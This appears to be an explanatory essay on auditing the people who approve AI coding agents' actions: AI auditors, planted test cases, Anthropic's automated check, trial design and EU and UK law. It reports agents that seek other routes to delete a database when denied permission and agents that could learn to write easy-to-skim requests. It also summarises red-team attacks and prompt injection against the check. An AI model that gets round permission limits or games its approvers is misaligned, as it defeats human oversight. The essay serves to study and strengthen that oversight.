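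False objections can cancel out the benefit. Of the 982 approvals in the first table, 12 were wrongful. An AI auditor that objected to 90 percent of the wrongful approvals and 5 percent of the sound ones would flag about 59 cases, including 11 wrongful approvals. A person who examined those 59 would find far more wrongful approvals than in a random sample of the same size, which would contain 0.7 on average. But an AI auditor that objected to good items as often as the most sensitive model in the astrophysics study would flag more than 560 sound approvals, and the person checking them might soon start dismissing its objections without reading them.

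An AI auditor is therefore more useful for choosing cases than for certifying approvals. Even one that noticed only a quarter of the wrongful approvals could direct a human auditor to some of them. To estimate what the AI misses, the company would still need people who had not seen its verdicts to judge a random sample of the cases it passed. The AI auditor would also benefit from different evidence than the approver had, such as a record of which files an approved script changes when run in an isolated copy of the system. Otherwise, it may accept the agent's explanation for the same reason the approver did.

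### Who checks the last checker?

Every solution so far adds another person or model who could also stop looking. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows how serious this can be when nobody in the chain has a conscience. Suppose an auditor discovers a wrongful approval that would lose the approver 1,000 minutes. The approver would give the auditor up to 1,000 minutes to keep quiet, so the company has to offer the auditor more than that to report it. But a reward that large tempts the auditor to make accusations without looking. Someone must check the accusations and punish false ones, and the auditor may then bribe that person, who therefore needs an even larger reward.

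Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have an upper limit, nobody in a chain of auditors checking auditors investigates honestly. This is because if the last checker doesn't investigate, the one before has no reason to, and so on back to the first auditor. Arranging the checkers in a circle, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, doesn't remove the problem, since people who indirectly check each other can agree to be lenient with everyone.

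The proof assumes that people care only about rewards and can always strike a corrupt bargain. That is too pessimistic for an ordinary workplace, since most of the fundraising callers didn't cheat even when they could. Strulovici himself concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. A company therefore doesn't need an endless chain of auditors, but it has to decide what to put at the end of the chain.

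Adding another layer of checking takes little work, but higher layers soon review too few cases to be informative. If each layer re-examines 20 percent of the cases below it, 20 audits a week lead to four back-checks and fewer than one check on the back-checker. In a quarter, the top layer would review about ten cases, with a 10 percent chance that any was a wrongful approval. Who does the checking also matters. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compares the PCAOB's reports with the earlier system of peer reviews among accounting firms. The PCAOB's results distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but the study found no evidence that the peer reviews did.

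Outside outcomes, such as court rulings, corrected accounts and security incidents, are useful because no auditor produces them, but they are slow and rare. Suppose twenty approvers together make 1,040 wrongful approvals in a quarter, and one in 100 leads to an incident that someone notices. That is about ten incidents a quarter. If auditors examine 5 percent of approvals, they will have examined the approval behind only about one incident every two quarters. The company can learn more by giving auditors the log of every approval that led to an incident, up to the moment of consent, mixed with ordinary cases and without mentioning the incident. It should first leave out cases in which nobody could have foreseen the harm.

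Rotation deals with friendships between auditors and the people they check, but not with laziness or a faulty standard that all auditors share. Gujarat's old rules stopped an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were common anyway, because the plant still chose the next auditor. Random assignment removes that choice. Duflo and colleagues note that assigning an auditor for several years may be better where learning about a client takes a long time, as in finance. A company could assign every case at random when auditors can judge the approvals from a log.

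Planted cases are the most practical way for most companies to end the chain of checks, because the right answer is known in advance and nobody else has to judge the verdict. Somebody still has to plant them and report the results honestly. In Rahman's example this is Ann, who loses money if Bob doesn't count. At a company, it should be someone who would have to handle the damage from a bad approval, not a manager whose performance is measured by the audit's pass rate.

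## Running and testing an audit of approvals for AI agents

Before a company audits approvals, it has to decide which ones to ask people for. Every unnecessary approval takes the approver's time and may take the auditor's too. Automated checks can take over many approvals, and the case for using them is fairly strong for routine commands but much weaker for the few that could do lasting damage.

### What people add to an automated check

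Anthropic reports that in the planted-case study, its automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed. Having testers review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

That is a tiny gain, but these testers had little to lose and many routine prompts to click through. The study doesn't show how many of the 116 commands developers would stop if an agent asked for approval only five times a day, always about their own live systems. The announcement also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands.

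Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under the automated check.

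Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates. If the pipeline flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions but 3 in 100 automated ones, then out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven automated ones would contain serious harm, and automated mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Many users in manual mode had also written rules that let commands run without asking them, so some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone approving them.

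Two outside firms tested the check with attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could differ considerably. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through malicious instructions in the material they read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded with it off, so this test shows little about what the check adds.

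### Whether to replace approvers or support them

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that people who approve actions repeatedly soon do it badly. He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. Amazon relies instead on limiting what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log shows which employee it was acting for, and that employee is responsible for any damage.

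A permission limit doesn't depend on an approver staying alert. But Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting a database and, if they lack permission, look for another way to do it. He has had much better results from also telling the agent why the action would do harm, though his evidence is Amazon's own experience, not a controlled test. Holding employees responsible may also achieve less than he hopes. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check more.

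Mitchell and colleagues agree that approvers tire, but conclude that developers and employers should support them better. Nobody can test an agent in advance on everything it might do, so Mitchell and colleagues want people to judge its actions as they happen. They also warn that relying on agents erodes the skills people need to do this. And if developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's yes counts as a success, so agents could learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim.

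The paper's remedies include having approvers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, presenting related actions together, and scheduling breaks and regular practice without AI. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation. The paper doesn't test them on people who approve agents' actions.

The two positions partly overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do unasked, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need human judgment. We don't yet know whether people working in good conditions would catch enough of what the automation misses. Anthropic's result of 6 in 116 comes from poor conditions, so a company would have to measure this with its own staff.

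### A programme for twenty developers

Suppose twenty developers at a company use coding agents. The company blocks some actions, such as deleting backups. A human approver decides on five kinds of action: changing or deleting live data, making payments, granting access rights, sending anything outside the company, and creating rules that let commands run without approval. An automated check handles everything else. It also runs on those five kinds, but the approver sees its result only after deciding, and either can stop the action.

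This leaves each developer with about 25 requests a week. Each request lists the action's effects, such as the rows a deletion would remove. A colleague with no stake in the task decides whether to approve deletions and payments.

Much of the rest resembles the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist includes sampling decision logs at a set rate, such as 10 percent, and including both positive and negative outcomes. It also includes planting anomalies regularly and limiting the workload per shift. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment and reports no trials of these measures.

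The table shows what the programme might take each week. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Cases per week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers check planted cases | 20 | 3 | 1.0 |
| A tester adapts the planted cases to current work | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| An auditor re-examines randomly chosen approvals | 50 | 6 | 5.0 |
| The auditor re-examines all rejections | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
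| The auditor examines actions that no person approved | 20 | 6 | 2.0 |
| The auditor judges invented wrongful approvals | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| The tester writes those invented records | 5 | 12 | 1.0 |
| A second auditor back-checks objections and some passes | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Feedback and reporting | | | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 16.8 |

Approvals take 25 hours a week if each takes three minutes, so the audit adds about two thirds to the time spent on oversight. Suppose 1 percent of the 500 weekly requests are bad, and the audit doubles the approvers' catch rate from 14 to 28 percent. It then prevents 0.7 wrongful approvals a week, and is worthwhile only if the average wrongful approval does more than 24 hours' worth of damage. Losing a live database easily does that much damage, but most routine commands don't, which is another reason to leave them to the automated check. If approvers used to click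 through requests without reading them, the time they now spend reading also counts as time added by the audit.

Nearly all the deterrence comes from the planted cases, and the random audit is there to measure real mistakes. If an approver who checks carefully catches 80 percent of bad items, 1,000 checks prevent the approver from missing about 31 planted cases. The same checks prevent only 0.6 findings in the random audit, even if the auditor recognises three quarters of the wrongful approvals in the sample.

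Each developer sees one planted case a week and learns the result at once. Developers who miss a case get a short explanation of the danger. Three misses in four weeks lead to a conversation with a manager about workload, training or habits. Someone who stops only 14 percent of planted cases has a 90 percent chance of missing three or more in any four-week period, compared with 3 percent for someone who stops 80 percent. But over a year of such periods, the more careful approver has a 30 percent chance of doing so at least once, so the conversation should not count as a disciplinary measure.

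### The monthly report

A report on four weeks of this programme might contain the following invented results.

| Measure | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases stopped | 34 of 80 (42%) | The 95% confidence interval is 32 to 53%, so a change of less than 15 points next month could be chance |
| Wrongful approvals found | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | The interval is 0.1 to 3.6%, too wide to show a monthly trend |
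| Invented wrongful approvals the auditor objected to | 15 of 20 (75%) | The real rate of wrongful approvals is probably nearer 1.3% than 1.0% |
| Rejections that were wrongful | 22 of 40 (55%) | Approvers stopped about one good request in 90 |
| Median time per request | 70 seconds, down from 95 | Approvers may be tiring, or the prompts may have become clearer |
| New rules that let commands run unasked | 9 | Someone should read each one |

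The report should go to someone who would have to deal with the damage from a bad approval. It should give figures for the team rather than rank individuals, because four planted cases per person are far too few for a ranking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers can use such data for workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve the number itself. If the company set a target for time per request, for instance, approvers could meet it by leaving the window open.

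The EDPS checklist also recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the automated system changes. A new model may make mistakes that approvers haven't learned to spot, so the tester should base some new planted cases on mistakes the new model makes.

### A trial of announced audits

The programme relies heavily on evidence from call centres, village roads and airports. To test whether it works for people who approve agents' actions, a company could randomly assign half of its approvers to announced audits and the other half to no audits. It would plant the same extra cases in both groups to measure their catch rates. These cases would not be part of the audit and would have no consequences for anyone.

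The number of approvers needed depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates without and with audits, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

approvers, each with one planted case. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 14 to 28 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.322 / 0.0196, or about 130 approvers per group. For a rise from 14 to 21 percent, it is about 460.

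Testing each approver several times reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point, because results from the same person tend to be alike. If ρ is the correlation between two results from one approver, testing that approver on m cases gives as much information as testing m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) approvers on one case each. The table shows how many planted cases each approver would need to see for the audit to detect the rise from 14 to 28 percent.

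| Approvers per group | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25 | 6 | 10 | Impossible |
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 130 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Buser and colleagues' study of airport screeners, 100 planted cases gave a reliability of 0.7, which implies a ρ of about 0.02. Developers may differ more from one another than the screeners did, because nobody has selected and trained them for this task. If a few developers read everything and the rest read nothing, ρ is close to 1 and extra cases add almost no information.

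The trial could also separate deterrence from learning. Neither group has audits for the first four weeks, which serve as a baseline. The company then announces audits to one group but holds back every verdict for another four weeks. A difference between the groups in that period is evidence of deterrence. For the next eight weeks, the company gives the audited group verdicts and feedback, and any further improvement suggests learning. The company then announces the end of the audits and measures both groups for four more weeks to see which effects last. With one measurement case a week, each four-week comparison needs 35 approvers per group if ρ is 0.02, or 42 if it is 0.1.

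Some details could spoil the result:

- If the audit includes planted cases of its own, the other group should see equally many, without feedback or consequences. Otherwise, approvers in the audited group might improve just because they meet bad requests more often.
- Approvers who share an office will talk about the audits. The company can assign whole teams instead of individuals, but then needs many teams.
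- Some approvers may avoid audits by writing rules that let commands run unasked. The company should still count them in the group it assigned them to, because dropping them would hide a harmful effect of the audit.
- Everyone should hear beforehand that the company sometimes tests its approval prompts, and managers should not see individual results during the trial.

The company also has to measure wrongful rejections and time spent. An auditor who doesn't know which group an approver belongs to can re-examine the rejections from both groups. To detect a rise in wrongful rejections from 1 to 3 percent of good requests, the trial needs about 770 good requests per group, and somewhat more because results from the same person are alike. Ten approvers who each handle 25 requests a week would produce 770 in just over three weeks. Before the trial starts, the company should write down how much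 extra time and how many extra wrongful rejections it would accept for each wrongful approval prevented.

### What a small team can do

A team of twenty can split into two groups of ten, but it could reliably detect only a large effect. With 20 planted cases per person and ρ at 0.1, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 14 to about 34 percent.

Comparing each approver's decisions before and after the audits begin is more efficient, because it removes lasting differences between people. If each of the twenty approvers sees seven planted cases in each period, the team has 140 cases per period. But this comparison also picks up the effects of anything else that changed, such as a new model or an approaching deadline. Starting the audits for a few people at a time, in random order, makes those effects easier to separate from the effects of the audits, but requires more planted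 cases. Several companies could also run the same small trial and pool their results.

Even a team of eight can find out whether its approvals offer much protection. If each member sees eight planted cases and the team stops 14 percent of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, or somewhat more if members differ a lot. That estimate is precise enough to show that the approvals offer little protection. The team could then reduce the number of requests or improve the prompts without waiting for proof that an audit would help.

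### What the law requires

The law may prevent a company from replacing people with an automated check for some decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for screening job applicants but probably not an ordinary coding agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. If the system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

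These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Technical standards are meant to spell out the requirements, but by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

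Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems, because automation bias also depends on the context in which people work. The power to override a system is of little use if managers discourage people from using it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes this happening in Polish job centres, which used an algorithm to decide how much support unemployed people received. Advisers could overrule the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

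UK data protection law restricts significant decisions about people, such as refusing credit or a benefit, when they are made without meaningful human involvement, and requires safeguards for them. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person with the authority to change the decision considers the relevant information before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The guidance is out for consultation and will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

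An audit can therefore help show that approvers really consider each case, but it can't replace them where the law requires a person. The EDPS also warns that reviewers who sample decisions afterwards may find the harm already done, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of a mistake.

Regulators recommend some of the tools in the programme above. In *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, the ICO expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI, give reviewers manageable caseloads, and be able to re-examine decisions if one reviewer proves unreliable. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is similar to planting bad cases.

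### Designing for distrust

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) criticises the draft AI Act for demanding effective oversight without explaining how to achieve it. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. In an audit of approvals, the approver is the first-degree overseer and the auditor is the second-degree overseer. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and Laux argues that institutions should plan for these failures from the start.

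The argument comes from democratic theory. Citizens have good reason to trust a government that faces elections, courts and a free press, because these institutions assume that officials may fail or abuse their power. Laux proposes six principles for treating overseers of AI in the same way:

- organisations justify their use of the system and its oversight;
- overseers serve limited terms;
- several people decide together;
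- each oversight body has a narrow remit;
- people affected can go to court;
- the public can see how oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

The evidence on auditors supports some of these principles better than others. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to the same factory, which is a reason to limit auditors' terms. An independent court revealed problems at the Board of Veterans' Appeals that the Board's own accuracy rate did not show. But the Board also decided by majority vote whether something counted as an error, which filtered out objections, so deciding together is safer if any one auditor can send a case to someone outside the group.

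Distrust could also discourage people who would have been careful anyway, though the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Applying the rules to everyone, including managers and auditors, probably helps, because then nobody has to take them as a personal accusation. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions and did not test the principles in an experiment. Transparency is probably the easiest principle for a company to adopt. A company that tells customers a person approves everything its agents do to their data could also publish the share of planted bad cases that its reviewers stop.
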